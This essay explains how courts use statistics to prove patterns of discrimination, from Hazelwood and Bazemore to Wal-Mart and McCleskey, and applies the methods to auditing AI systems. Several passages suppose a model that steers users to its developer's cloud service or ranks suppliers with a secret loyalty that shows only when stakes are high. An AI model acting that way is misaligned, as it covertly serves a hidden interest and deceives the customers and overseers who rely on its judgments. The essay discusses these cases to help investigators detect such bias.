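Stevens thought the government had already won. About a third of the teachers Hazelwood had recently hired lived in the city when they got their jobs, so the district was plainly recruiting there. He added that even the smaller pool did not help the district much, because hiring 15 Black teachers when one would expect 23 was still evidence of discrimination, though weak, and did not rebut the rest of the government's case. Justice Brennan, who voted with the majority, agreed with him on this. The appeals court had found 16 Black applicants whose rejections Hazelwood had not adequately explained, and Stevens noted that this closely matched his estimate that the district would have hired 30 or 40 Black teachers under a fair process.

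### Two or three standard deviations

The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Castaneda* that, in large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. It used the same standard in *Hazelwood*, but added that courts do not always need precise calculations. An unbiased process produces a gap of at least two standard deviations, in either direction, about 5 per cent of the time, and a gap of at least three about 0.3 per cent of the time. The two thresholds are therefore quite different, since an unbiased employer would reach the first about 17 times as often as the second.

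The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. It is easily mistaken for the probability that the employer is innocent. In a footnote to his *Hazelwood* dissent, Stevens reported a law clerk's calculation that random selection from the smaller pool would produce so large a shortfall only about 5 per cent of the time. That does not mean there was a 95 per cent chance that Hazelwood had discriminated.

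If 100 of 1,000 employers discriminate, a test that an unbiased employer fails 5 per cent of the time will wrongly flag 45 of the 900 unbiased employers. If the test also flags 60 of the 100 that discriminate, then 45 of the 105 flagged employers, or 43 per cent, are unbiased. If 500 of the 1,000 discriminate, the same test flags 25 unbiased employers and 300 biased ones, so only 8 per cent of those flagged are unbiased. The p-value threshold is the same in both cases, but the results differ because discrimination is more common in the second.

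At 29 standard deviations, this mistake makes little difference to whether chance could explain the disparity. But the p-value addresses only chance, so even a probability of 1 in 10<sup>140</sup> does not weaken Burger's objection about literacy.

People also mistake statistical significance for the size of a bias. The number of standard deviations depends on the number of decisions as well as on how lopsided they are. If an employer picks men 51 per cent of the time when 50 per cent is fair, the excess is 0.2 standard deviations after 100 decisions, 2 after 10,000 and 20 after a million, although the preference is the same size throughout. If another employer makes ten hires from a pool that is 20 per cent Black and hires no Black applicants, the shortfall is only 1.6 standard deviations. The second employer may be far more biased than the first, but a court that requires two standard deviations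 would not infer bias from the disparity. A useful report of a disparity therefore gives the difference in percentage points as well as the number of standard deviations.

### When the employer does not explain

Jason Bent's *The Telltale Sign of Discrimination* draws on economic models of how courts should allocate burdens of proof. Bent emphasizes the parties' access to evidence, which explains why an employer's silence can be informative. If the employer's records contain an innocent explanation for a gross disparity, the employer can find it more easily than anyone else and has a strong reason to produce it. If the employer offers no explanation, the court can infer that it probably didn't have a good one.

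Suppose, for illustration, that the statistics put the probability of discrimination at 50 per cent, that 90 per cent of innocent employers in this position could document an explanation, and that only 30 per cent of guilty employers could produce one as convincing. A guilty employer is then seven times as likely as an innocent one to stay silent (70 per cent against 10), so silence raises the probability of discrimination to about 88 per cent. If a fire had destroyed everyone's records, so that innocent and guilty employers were equally likely to stay silent, silence would leave the probability at 50 per cent.

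*Castaneda* fits this account well. Only the commissioners could explain how they had picked the names, and the state never called them to testify. The U.S. Supreme Court found the lack of evidence inexplicable and held it against Texas. It added that a commissioner's bare denial that ethnicity had mattered would not have rescued the state's case. A biased commissioner would offer such a denial as readily as an unbiased one.

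Hazelwood had called only one witness, who testified about how many people had applied and been hired, but the U.S. Supreme Court gave the district another chance to produce evidence. Stevens objected that a losing party can always imagine evidence it might have offered. The difference between the two results is easier to understand if a party's silence multiplies the odds of discrimination already set by the statistics. Texas left a gap of 29 standard deviations unexplained, while the gap in Hazelwood might have been only 1.7. Silence may also have an ordinary explanation, such as a lawyer who thought the other side's figures were too weak to need an answer.

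Bent would let claimants use the theory in age and disability cases, but not in hostile work environment claims. The distinction fits his emphasis on access to evidence, because a harassed worker usually knows what her colleagues said and depends less on the employer's files.

### Pattern claims against algorithms

Most legal writing on biased algorithms concerns disparate impact. Selmi argues that pattern-or-practice claims also suit some of these cases and can lead to much better remedies. Claimants start with similar statistics under either theory, but a successful pattern-or-practice claim can also bring damages of up to $300,000 for each claimant.

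The employer also loses the business-necessity defence, as it does in any claim of intentional discrimination. Suppose a company ranks applicants with a model that scores women lower, and can show that high scorers sell more. That evidence might help to justify the model in a disparate-impact suit, but in a pattern suit the company has to challenge the statistics or offer another explanation for them. Sears, for example, persuaded a federal appeals court in 1988 that women were less interested than men in its commission sales jobs.

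According to Selmi, local governments have brought pattern claims against mortgage lenders. The lenders typically reply that independent brokers made many of the decisions, but a federal court in Maryland rejected that argument in 2019. Selmi says that *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011) probably made large class actions harder to bring, but that it addressed the standard for pattern claims only indirectly.

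Selmi thinks the theory fits best where a company relies on data it knows is biased. His example is a hiring algorithm that Amazon built from data about its existing workforce. The algorithm treated being a man as a sign of success and marked down résumés that indicated the applicant was a woman. Amazon never used it to hire anyone. Selmi believes a pattern claim would probably have been appropriate if Amazon had done so while knowing about the bias.

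This argument is weakest where it infers the company's intent from the model's behavior. When human managers make the choices and chance and legitimate differences are ruled out, the remaining explanation is that somebody decided based on the trait. But a trained model can respond to a trait without anyone at the company wanting it to or knowing that it does. Selmi's condition of knowledge mostly solves this problem in the Amazon example, because a company that keeps using a model after learning that it marks women down for being women has adopted that treatment as its own. The theory applies less easily to a model that rewards unbroken years of employment. The company may know that women will score lower on average, but, as with the night shift, knowing about that effect does not amount to intending it.

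An investigator who suspects an AI system of favouring one supplier can avoid the problem of small numbers by having the system rank the same bids many times. However, the binomial formula requires independent draws, and ten thousand rankings of one tender all share whatever was peculiar about that tender, so they cannot substitute for rankings of ten thousand different tenders. With that many runs, even a 51 to 49 split is two standard deviations from an even split, so the investigator also has to report how large the disparity is.

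The rule against pleading business necessity is also useful for AI systems. Suppose a developer's model recommends the developer's own cloud service in 70 per cent of close comparisons. The developer would have to show that its service was better on the criteria the customers had set. It could not defend the pattern by showing that the recommendations are profitable or that customers seem content with them.

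## Innocent explanations of a pattern

A developer whose model recommends the developer's own cloud service in 70 per cent of close comparisons may say that the service really is a little better. Employers often respond to a large disparity in the same way, accepting the figures but pointing to a confounder. This is a legitimate factor that differs between the groups and could produce the disparity without any bias. Some of these explanations are excuses, but a real confounder can make an institution that slightly favours women look biased against them.

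### Two departments at Berkeley

In autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted about 44 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women. With so many applicants, chance could not plausibly explain the gap. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues looked for the departments responsible, and reported in *Science* in 1975 that very few had favoured men. The figures for two of the largest departments, which textbooks label A and F, show how an overall gap can arise even so.

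| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| Both together | 534 of 1,198 (45%) | 113 of 449 (25%) |

Each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, yet men had a far higher admission rate overall. Most of the men had applied to department A, which admitted nearly two-thirds of its applicants, while three-quarters of the women had applied to department F, which rejected almost everyone. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

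A fair comparison requires calculating the expected number of women separately for each department. If departments A and F had each admitted men and women at the same rate, without changing their total admissions, they would have admitted about 92 women between them. They admitted 113, 21 more than expected. Pooling the two departments first would give an expected 176 women and an apparent shortfall of 63.

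Applicants' choice of department is an innocent explanation only if they chose freely. If Berkeley had steered women towards department F, the same table would show how it kept them out. Bickel and his colleagues thought that upbringing and schooling had pushed women towards crowded fields long before they applied. That would clear the admissions committees of bias, but not the people who had raised and taught the women.

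### What a regression may leave out

Splitting the data works well for one factor with a few values. But pay depends on several factors, and if an investigator divided a workforce by degree, length of service and job, many of the subgroups would contain only one person. Regression avoids this by using data on all the employees together to estimate how much each factor adds to salary and how much difference remains between the groups being compared. *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression*, Rubinfeld's chapter in a manual on scientific evidence for American judges, gives the example of a sex-discrimination case in which the employer attributes salaries to education and experience and the employee claims that sex also affects them.

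A regression for race and pay might look like this:

salary = a + (b × Black) + (c × education) + (d × tenure) + (e × job title) + remainder

"Black" equals 1 for a Black employee and 0 for a white one, and tenure is length of service. The key number is b, the estimated difference in pay between a Black and a white employee with the same education, tenure and job title. The remainder is the part of one person's salary that the listed factors don't explain.

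The federal government used these factors in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a U.S. Supreme Court case. The North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service's agents advised farmers and households. Until August 1965 the Service had a white branch and a "Negro branch", and it paid Black employees less. It then merged the branches, but some of the pay gap remained. The government's expert estimated that a Black employee earned $331 a year less than a comparable white employee in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. Both gaps were statistically significant, but the smaller gap for 1981 was not.

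The appeals court refused to treat the regressions as evidence of discrimination because they left out some measurable factors that might affect pay. All nine Supreme Court justices disagreed. Justice Brennan wrote that leaving out a factor normally affects how much a regression proves, not whether a court may consider it, although some regressions are too incomplete to be relevant at all. An official of the Service had said that pay depended on education, tenure, job title and job performance, and the government's model included three of the four. Claimants can meet the civil standard of proof without accounting for everything that affects pay.

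A missing factor distorts b only if it affects pay and also differs between Black and white employees. In the simplest case:

distortion in b = effect of the missing factor on pay × difference between the groups in that factor

The appeals court worried that some counties gave larger raises than others. If working in a county that gave smaller raises lowered an agent's salary by $1,000 a year, the share of Black agents who worked in such counties would have to be 33 percentage points higher than the share of white agents to explain a gap of $331. The government had evidence that Black agents were not concentrated in the counties that contributed little. County funding could therefore have had a large effect on salaries without explaining the racial gap.

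Earlier work experience is a more promising explanation. In its 1984 ruling in *Bazemore v. Friday*, the appeals court mentioned that the Service paid new agents more for relevant experience, and tenure does not measure experience gained before joining. If white agents had arrived with more of it, b would overstate the discrimination. The Service could have tested this, but the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Service had simply declared that many factors affect salary, without trying to show that accounting for them would eliminate the gap.

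Other courts have also expected parties to do more than name a missing factor. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), the Second Circuit asked whether including the omitted factor would weaken the disparity. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes a trial judge who accepted that a regression might be insignificant if it left out relevant factors, but still told the government, as the defendant, to rework the figures with those factors or find other evidence against the claim. Rubinfeld similarly advises that if older employees of a computer company earn less, the company may say that their technical skills are out of date, but it may also have to show that those skills affect productivity.

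Courts do not always give claimants this much help. Rutherglen's *Class Claims* cites a 2015 decision in which the Second Circuit said that statistics must make other plausible explanations "very unlikely". A strict reading would require claimants to disprove explanations that nobody has tested, often without the records they would need. I think the approach in *Bazemore* is better. The claimant accounts for the main factors that the employer says it uses, and the employer, who has the files, shows whether anything else matters.

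### When a control hides the bias

The Extension Service also had a historical explanation for the gap, which had begun before Title VII applied to public employers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the Service, because each pay cheque that gave a Black employee less than a similar white employee was a new wrong. If the Service's expert had controlled for each agent's 1965 salary, the racial gap might have disappeared from the regression, because the 1965 salaries already contained it. These salaries would have been a tainted variable, a control factor that is itself a product of the suspected bias.

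Ratings can hide bias in the same way. Suppose a supervisor rates 100 men and 100 women who are equally good at their jobs, and gives high ratings to 60 of the men but only 40 of the women. The company then promotes half the people with high ratings and a tenth of the rest.

| Rating | Men promoted | Women promoted |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Low | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
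| Both together | 34 of 100 (34%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

As at Berkeley, the women's disadvantage disappears within each row, and a regression that controlled for ratings would show no effect of sex on promotion. But here the supervisor's ratings caused the whole gap. No calculation with these figures can reveal that, so an investigator has to find out where the ratings came from.

One of two possible examples in *Bazemore* is the Service's ranking of agents into quartiles by performance, which influenced their pay. According to the appeals court, the rankings were the only discretionary part of setting salaries, so they would have given a biased supervisor the best opportunity to discriminate. The Service's expert estimated the racial pay gap for 1975 at $384 without accounting for the rankings and $475 after accounting for them. The rankings therefore did not hide the gap, though the larger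 figure is shaky because a fifth of the data was missing and the expert could not explain the increase.

Job title is a less obvious example. The government's regressions compared people with the same title, but the government also claimed that the Service discriminated in choosing its county chairmen. If that was true, some Black agents had lower titles because of their race, and comparing them only with white agents who had the same title would have understated what discrimination cost them.

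Even where an employer posts its staff can reflect discrimination. In *Segar v. Civiletti* (1981), a case about agents of the Drug Enforcement Administration, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that race and ethnicity influenced where the agency sent its agents. If some postings offered better chances of promotion, a promotion study that controlled for posting could have hidden part of the discrimination. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), part of the latest edition of the judges' manual, now includes the question of whether an explanatory factor is endogenous. The term covers factors that partly result from what the regression is supposed to explain.

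### Harvard's personal rating

A biased rating usually contains some real information, which makes it hard to say whether experts should leave it out of their analysis. This problem arose in the lawsuit that Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, brought against Harvard. At the 2018 trial, both sides accepted that Harvard's admissions officers gave Asian American applicants lower personal ratings, on average, than white applicants. The rating covered qualities such as kindness, courage and integrity.

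Peter Arcidiacono, an economist who testified for the challengers, left the personal rating out of his main model because he thought race had influenced it. He found a statistically significant penalty for being Asian American. David Card, who testified for Harvard, kept the rating in because it measured something Harvard cared about that grades did not capture. He found no significant penalty. They also disagreed about other choices, including whether to count recruited athletes and the children of alumni.

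The challengers pointed out that alumni interviewers, who had met the applicants, gave the two groups similar personal ratings. Harvard replied that its officers also read essays and letters from teachers and school counsellors, which could differ between the groups for reasons beyond Harvard's control. The trial judge ruled for Harvard in 2019, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court struck down Harvard's use of race in admissions in 2023 on other grounds and did not settle the dispute between the economists.

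Each economist had a sound objection to the other's model. If the rating was partly fair and partly biased, controlling for it would hide some of the penalty, and leaving it out would count some real differences as bias. The true penalty would probably lie between the two estimates. An expert who reports both models at least shows the court how much the estimated penalty depends on the rating.

### Interest in the job at Sears

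Courts have even more trouble with a factor that nobody has measured. At the retailer Sears, Roebuck, the staff who sold expensive goods on commission were mostly men and earned much more than other sales staff. Between 1973 and 1980, women made up about 61 per cent of applicants for full-time sales jobs but about 27 per cent of those Sears hired for full-time commission sales. The EEOC sued Sears and lost. According to Rubinfeld, the appeals court called regression an accepted way to prove disparate treatment, but upheld the trial judge's finding that the agency's regressions did not accurately reflect how Sears made its decisions.

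Sears argued that women were less interested in commission sales jobs. Selmi (2011), in *Theorizing Systemic Disparate Treatment Law*, lists possible reasons, such as the pressure, the hours and the uncertain pay. He claims only that these reasons were plausible enough to need an answer. Selmi thinks a court would readily have inferred discrimination if Black workers had been underrepresented instead of women, because nobody had a good reason to think Black and white workers wanted different jobs. The EEOC also had no witness who said Sears had refused her a commission job because she was a woman.

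The explanation was plausible, but it also had to account for the size of the disparity. If Sears chose fairly, the figures imply that male applicants were about four times as likely as female applicants to want the work and be suited to it. That is possible for a job selling car parts, but it is much more than a slight difference in taste. Interest could also have been a tainted variable, meaning one that discrimination had itself affected, since a woman who saw only men selling refrigerators might not have asked for the job.

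If managers say that women do not want a job but have no data to support this, Selmi thinks the belief is probably a stereotype, and therefore evidence for the claimants. He describes a later case against Lucky Stores, a grocery chain, in which the company's expert left out applications for jobs other than the ones in dispute. Women submitted 55 per cent of the applications for "any job", which suggests that many of them would have considered the disputed jobs too. The judge found the expert's conclusions unreliable.

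### Thousands of managers at Wal-Mart

The women who sued Wal-Mart wanted to represent about 1.5 million current and former employees. Wal-Mart let managers in about 3,400 stores make most decisions about pay and promotion. The women argued that this discretion and the company's culture had left them with lower pay and fewer promotions. Women held about 70 per cent of the hourly jobs and 33 per cent of the management jobs.

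In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the women's claims did not have enough in common for a single class action. Justice Scalia found it unbelievable that so many managers would use their discretion in the same way without some common direction. He wrote that a regional or national gap between men and women did not show a gap in every store, since a few very biased stores could produce it. The Court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated.

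Scalia is right that a company-wide average doesn't show what happened at each store. Suppose that 100 stores each promote 20 people from a pool that is half female, and that women receive 800 of the 2,000 promotions instead of the expected 1,000. That total is 8.9 standard deviations below the expected number, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But every store might have promoted eight women, or 80 stores might have promoted ten each and the other 20 none. The company would need to change its whole promotion system in the first case and replace a few managers in the second.

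Store-by-store figures can distinguish the two cases, but they can also hide a small bias. A store that promotes eight women when one would expect ten is only 0.9 standard deviations short. If an expert tested each store separately, none of the 100 shortfalls would be statistically significant. Selmi reports that Wal-Mart's expert went further and analysed individual departments within stores, as she had done for other employers since the 1980s. A better method, which worked for Berkeley, is to calculate how many women each store would be expected to promote and then add up the differences from the actual numbers, which accounts for each store's circumstances while using the evidence from all of them.

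The plaintiffs' expert, the sociologist William Bielby, testified that stereotypes tend to influence subjective decisions. Before the Supreme Court ruled, Selmi criticised him for giving much the same testimony in case after case. The majority noted that Bielby could not say whether stereotypes had determined 0.5 per cent or 95 per cent of Wal-Mart's decisions.

The majority also compared the number of individual accounts of discrimination with the size of the class. *Teamsters* had about one account for every eight class members, while the Wal-Mart women offered about 120, or one for every 12,500. I don't find this ratio very informative, because how the lawyers found the witnesses matters more than how many other women worked for the company. If investigators had picked 120 women at random and most of them described similar treatment, that would be strong evidence about all 1.5 million,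 whereas the same accounts from 120 volunteers would show only that such things happened to some people.

Lawyers also disagree about how much individual accounts should matter. Rutherglen says that many courts require them but usually add that very strong statistics can be enough without them. Selmi considers them largely meaningless as proof of a pattern, except when they reveal how a company works. He prefers the case that 5,600 saleswomen made against the drug company Novartis, which included evidence of companywide practices that penalised pregnancy. A jury awarded about $250 million, mostly in punitive damages, and the parties later settled for more than $150 million.

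Discretion spread among many decision-makers is a weaker explanation for a pattern when thousands of firms use the same AI model to rank candidates. A federal court has treated a screening tool made by the software company Workday as a "unified policy". But customers can give the same model different instructions, so investigators still need to compare cases with similar instructions before they combine the results.

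### Suspended accounts

Political factions make similar accusations against social media companies. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American presidential election. Half had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. The researchers checked the accounts again nine months later (Oxford Internet Institute, *Social media users' actions rather than biased policies could drive differences*). The accounts that had shared the Trump hashtag were 4.4 times more likely to have been suspended (The Hill, *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias*).

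That is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the two groups of users also differed in what they had posted. The magazine Reason reports that the median user of the Trump hashtag had shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites as the median user of the Biden hashtag. A platform enforcing a politically neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have suspended more Trump supporters. The accounts that used the Trump hashtag were also more likely to be bots, which a platform may have separate reasons to remove.

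Link quality would be a tainted variable if the people who judged the news sites disliked conservatives. To address this, Mosleh and colleagues also used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people and from groups made up only of Republicans. Trump supporters had shared more low-quality links by these ratings too. A Republican panel is a good check on the control because it has no obvious reason to mark down sites that Republicans like. The researchers found similar differences in sharing in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and surveys, covering 16 countries.

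*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) later used a different kind of judge, the users of Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). These users can mark a post as misleading, but a note needs agreement from a diverse set of them. Republicans had written 2.3 times as many of the flagged posts as Democrats, although they were not meaningfully overrepresented on the platform. Biased fact-checkers can't explain this result, but the volunteers choose which posts to examine and might examine one side's more closely.

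In a statement, MIT Sloan (2024), where some of the researchers work, concluded that the uneven suspensions are not evidence of biased policies. That is a reasonable reading of the gap alone. If a neutral platform and a biased one would both have suspended far more Trump supporters, the gap does little to tell them apart. But the study showed only that a neutral rule could have produced such a gap, not that Twitter was neutral. To look for bias, an investigator would compare users from the two sides who had shared similar numbers of low-quality links and otherwise behaved alike.

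### Quality scores from the suspected model

Suppose an AI system fact-checks politicians and marks 30 per cent of one party's statements as false but 15 per cent of the other's. The system may be biased, or the first party may have made false statements twice as often. Supporters of that party will find the second explanation insulting, but an investigator can't dismiss it for that reason. If the system is accurate, a rule that forced the two rates to be equal would make it inaccurate.

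Investigators can control for how accurate each statement was, but this may hide bias if the model under investigation also scores the accuracy. A model that favours the second party may also give that party's statements higher accuracy scores. Comparing statements with equal scores would then make the gap shrink or disappear, as it did with the supervisor's ratings. The same would happen with a biased model that ranks suppliers and also scores the quality of their bids.

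A second AI model is a safer check only if it does not share the first one's bias. Selmi's later essay on algorithms makes the familiar point that an algorithm built from discriminatory data will probably, though not necessarily, discriminate. Two models that learned from much the same text may favour the same company, and a model trained on the first one's answers is an even worse check. To assess suppliers, an investigator can use delivery records and prices instead. To assess political statements, people from both parties can judge the evidence without seeing the model's decision, much as the Republican panels judged news sites.

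Choices between equally good options, such as two adequate bids, help the investigator because no measure of quality is precise enough to settle them. If independent judges have called a thousand pairs of bids equal and the model still picks the same company in 700 of them, nobody can credit the result to better bids without naming something that all the judges missed. Selmi says that if every tie for a promotion goes to a man, the process itself is probably discriminatory, even when nobody can identify a particular woman who should have won.

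## From a proven pattern to a particular decision

A woman who lost one of those tied promotions will want to know whether she lost it because of her sex. She can't tell from proof that the process favours men, because men would have won some of the ties under a fair process too.

### Four hundred near-ties

Suppose a reviewer, either an official or an AI model, chooses between two bids 400 times, and each pair has one bid from a company, faction A, and one from a rival. Independent judges rated the two bids in each pair equal, so a neutral reviewer should pick A about 200 times, but this reviewer picks A 240 times.

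If each of the 400 choices is equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation is 10, so A has won four standard deviations more often than expected. A neutral reviewer would pick A at least that often in fewer than one in 25,000 such sets of decisions.

The next step is to compare neutrality with a 60 per cent tilt towards A. As with the manager's appointments, each win for A multiplies the odds of a tilt by 1.2 and each loss multiplies them by 0.8. With 240 wins and 160 losses, the whole record is

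1.2<sup>240</sup> × 0.8<sup>160</sup> ≈ 3,150

times as likely under the tilt as under neutrality. If only one reviewer in 1,000 has such a tilt, the odds start at 1 to 999. Multiplying by 3,150 brings them to about 3.15 to 1, a probability of 76 per cent.

That figure favours the accusers, because it assumes a 60 per cent tilt, which is the one that best fits 240 wins. With a 55 per cent tilt, the ratio is only about 410, and the same starting odds give a probability of 29 per cent. That is still high enough to turn a remote suspicion into a serious one.

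The rival who lost one particular bid has a much weaker case. If the bias only ever turned A's losses into wins, about 200 of A's 240 wins would have happened anyway, and bias produced the other 40, or one in six. Since there is a 24 per cent chance that the reviewer is neutral, the probability that this rival lost the contract because of bias is about 13 per cent. The 40 is an estimate, and with ordinary sampling error it could be anything from about 20 to 60.

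One in six is also a minimum, because the bias may have worked in both directions. A reviewer who drew lots without reading the bids, giving A a 60 per cent chance each time, would also produce about 240 wins for A. But a careful neutral reviewer would have given about 120 of those contests to the rival, and would have given A about 80 of the contests it lost. The totals are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which kind of reviewer this is.

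If the reviewer gave A all 400 near-ties, A would still have won about 200 of them fairly, as long as the bias worked in one direction. Each rival's chance of having lost through bias would be exactly one half, just short of "more likely than not". No single loser could win a claim on the figures alone, even though the favouritism was total and obvious to everyone.

Knowing where the favouritism occurred helps in judging a particular decision. Suppose A won 76 of the 80 defence contracts and 164 of the other 320. The excess is then 36 of the 76 defence wins, or nearly half, but only 4 of the other 164. This matters for a model with a secret loyalty, which might act on it only when the stakes are high. An investigator should choose the categories before looking at the results, though, because anyone who tries enough of them will find a lopsided one by chance.

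### Presumed victims

American courts deal with part of this gap by shifting the burden of proof to the employer. After the government showed that T.I.M.E.-D.C. regularly kept Black and Hispanic workers out of its line-driver jobs, the U.S. Supreme Court held that every minority worker who had applied without success since Title VII took effect was presumptively entitled to relief. The company could defeat an individual's claim only by proving that it had turned that person down for a lawful reason. The Court had adopted the same approach a year earlier in *Franks v. Bowman Transportation Co.* (1976), a class action.

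Workers who had never applied had to prove more. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that people who know of a discriminatory policy may not apply because they expect humiliation and "certain rejection". But some of these workers had probably never wanted to drive long distances, so each had to show that he would have applied if the company had not discriminated. The trial judge then had to balance the victims' interests against the expectations of innocent colleagues.

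The presumption suits a case as extreme as *Teamsters*. If the company's 180 Black and Spanish-surnamed drivers had been line drivers at the same rate as its white drivers, about 112 of them would have held those jobs, instead of 13. Assuming they wanted line-driver work as often as white drivers did, discrimination explains why roughly 99 of the 167 men in the lesser driving jobs, or 59 per cent, were not line drivers. A court that presumed each of the 167 to be a victim would therefore be right more often than wrong.

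With the 400 near-ties, the same presumption would be wrong about five times in six. The reviewer could seldom rebut it, because there would be a sensible reason for choosing A whether or not it had decided the choice. A court could still defend the presumption as fair, on the ground that the party that discriminated and keeps the records should bear the burden of the uncertainty, but that wouldn't make any particular rival a likely victim.

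Selmi reports that the individual hearings have proved too expensive and slow, so class claims settle and the settlements usually divide the money by formula. A formula can get the total right even when nobody can identify the victims. If each lost contract cost a rival $60,000, the bias did $2.4 million of damage in 40 contests, which is $10,000 for each of the 240 losers. Paying every loser that amount gives 200 of them money they were not owed and gives the 40 real victims a sixth of what they lost.

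A person suing alone has no such total to share. Eleven Asian American police officers at the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey sued over promotions to sergeant. No Asian American there had reached that rank by January 2001. Commanding officers recommended candidates at their own discretion, with no set criteria. Between August 1996 and January 2001, the Port Authority promoted 36 of the 259 white officers on its eligibility lists and none of the 12 Asian Americans. A jury found for seven of the eleven officers under all three theories of discrimination.

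On appeal, the Second Circuit held in *Chin v. Port Authority of New York & New Jersey* (Livingston, 2012) that private claimants outside a class action may not use the pattern-or-practice method. If they could, an individual who proved a pattern could make the employer prove that it had not discriminated against him. That would conflict with *Burdine*, in which the Supreme Court said that the burden of persuasion always stays with the claimant in an individual suit. Six other federal appeals courts had already ruled the same way as the Second Circuit.

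The court still upheld the verdict for the officers on liability, but ordered a new trial on damages because some of the lost promotions were too old. The officers' expert had estimated a probability of about 13 per cent that chance would produce the disparity, well above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Livingston reasoned that a strict 5 per cent rule would make statistics useless for so small a group. The jury had also seen evidence that some of the seven had longer service, or better attendance and disciplinary records, than white officers who were promoted. Pattern evidence could therefore support an individual claim, as long as the claimant also proved the other elements of the claim.

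In *Chin*, the Port Authority had destroyed at least 32 of the folders it used for promotions, but the court upheld the trial judge's refusal to tell the jury to hold the destruction against the Port Authority. The judge had considered the destruction merely negligent, and the officers had other evidence of their qualifications.

*The Telltale Sign of Discrimination* emphasizes access to evidence, which counts against the rule in *Chin*, because an employer has the same records and knows the same reasons whether one person sues or a thousand do. But the size of the disparity also matters. A lone claimant with the presumption would usually deserve to win in a case like *Teamsters* but usually not in the 400 near-ties, and no formula could correct the error across a group.

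A pattern may also fail to identify which official was responsible, because an agency can have a discriminatory record when only some of its staff discriminated. The Second Circuit addressed this problem in the same month in *Gould v. Chamberlin*, a suit against New York state officials. Wesley (2012) called the pattern framework "ill-suited" to establishing the liability of individual officials.

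### One death sentence in Georgia

In 1978 a Georgia jury convicted Warren McCleskey, who was Black, of murdering a white police officer during a furniture store robbery, and recommended a death sentence. Before the U.S. Supreme Court in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), he argued that the state's death-penalty system discriminated by race. His evidence was a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth.

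| Defendant and victim | Prosecutors sought death | Death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |

Murders vary in brutality and defendants have different criminal records, so Baldus collected data on 230 nonracial factors that might explain the gaps. The study's best-known figure comes from a model with 39 of these factors, in which the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for defendants charged with killing white people as for those charged with killing Black people. The ratio of the probabilities is smaller. In his dissent, Justice Brennan compared a rate of 11 per cent in white-victim cases with 5 per cent in similarly aggravated Black-victim cases. The defendant's own race made little difference in the same model,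 with an odds ratio of 1.1.

Baldus found that the victim's race had the largest effect where jurors had a real choice. Juries imposed no death sentences in the 88 least aggravated cases, and imposed them in 88 per cent of the 58 most aggravated. In the middle range, which included McCleskey's case, they imposed them in 34 per cent of cases with white victims and 14 per cent of cases with Black victims. Brennan linked this to the "liberation hypothesis" of Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966). When the evidence is close, jurors can follow their sentiments while believing that they are only resolving doubts about the facts, much as a bias can tip a decision between nearly equal options.

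Brennan also calculated how often race had decided the outcome. If 34 of every 100 middle-range defendants with white victims received death sentences, and 14 would have received them if their victims had been Black, then race accounted for 20 of the 34, or 59 per cent. The same subtraction gave 40 of 240 for the reviewer. The share is above half here because death sentences were rare when the victim was Black, so the excess makes up more of the total.

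The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. Justice Powell, writing for the majority, assumed the study was statistically valid, although the trial judge had found many faults in it, including missing data. Powell held that McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, and that he had offered no evidence specific to that case.

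Powell gave several reasons for treating sentencing differently from hiring or jury selection. Each jury was unique and could weigh countless facts about the crime and the defendant, so there was no common standard for comparing cases. The state had no practical way to answer the study, since jurors cannot testify about their motives and prosecutors should not have to defend old decisions. Discretion was so essential to criminal justice that the Court demanded "exceptionally clear proof" of its abuse. He also thought the record already contained a legitimate explanation for the sentence, because McCleskey had committed a crime for which Georgia law allowed the death penalty.

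That last reason is weak, because a legitimate explanation is available for every choice between two acceptable outcomes, as it was for each of the 300 appointments in the manager's files. The majority argues more persuasively in a footnote that a disparity in the decisions of one employer or jury commission can show a consistent policy of that body. The study, however, combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, each of which heard one case and disbanded. Even if race influenced many of them, McCleskey's twelve jurors had no record of other decisions from which anyone could learn whether it had influenced them.

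Powell also rejected a claim under the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments. He thought the study did not show a constitutionally significant risk of racial bias, and he worried that accepting the claim would lead to similar ones about other penalties, other groups and even defendants' looks. Brennan replied that this worry seemed to express "a fear of too much justice". He argued that the Court's earlier Eighth Amendment cases had asked whether a system created a substantial risk of arbitrary death sentences, and had never required proof that a particular sentence was arbitrary. He considered a 59 per cent chance that race had decided the matter plainly too high under that test.

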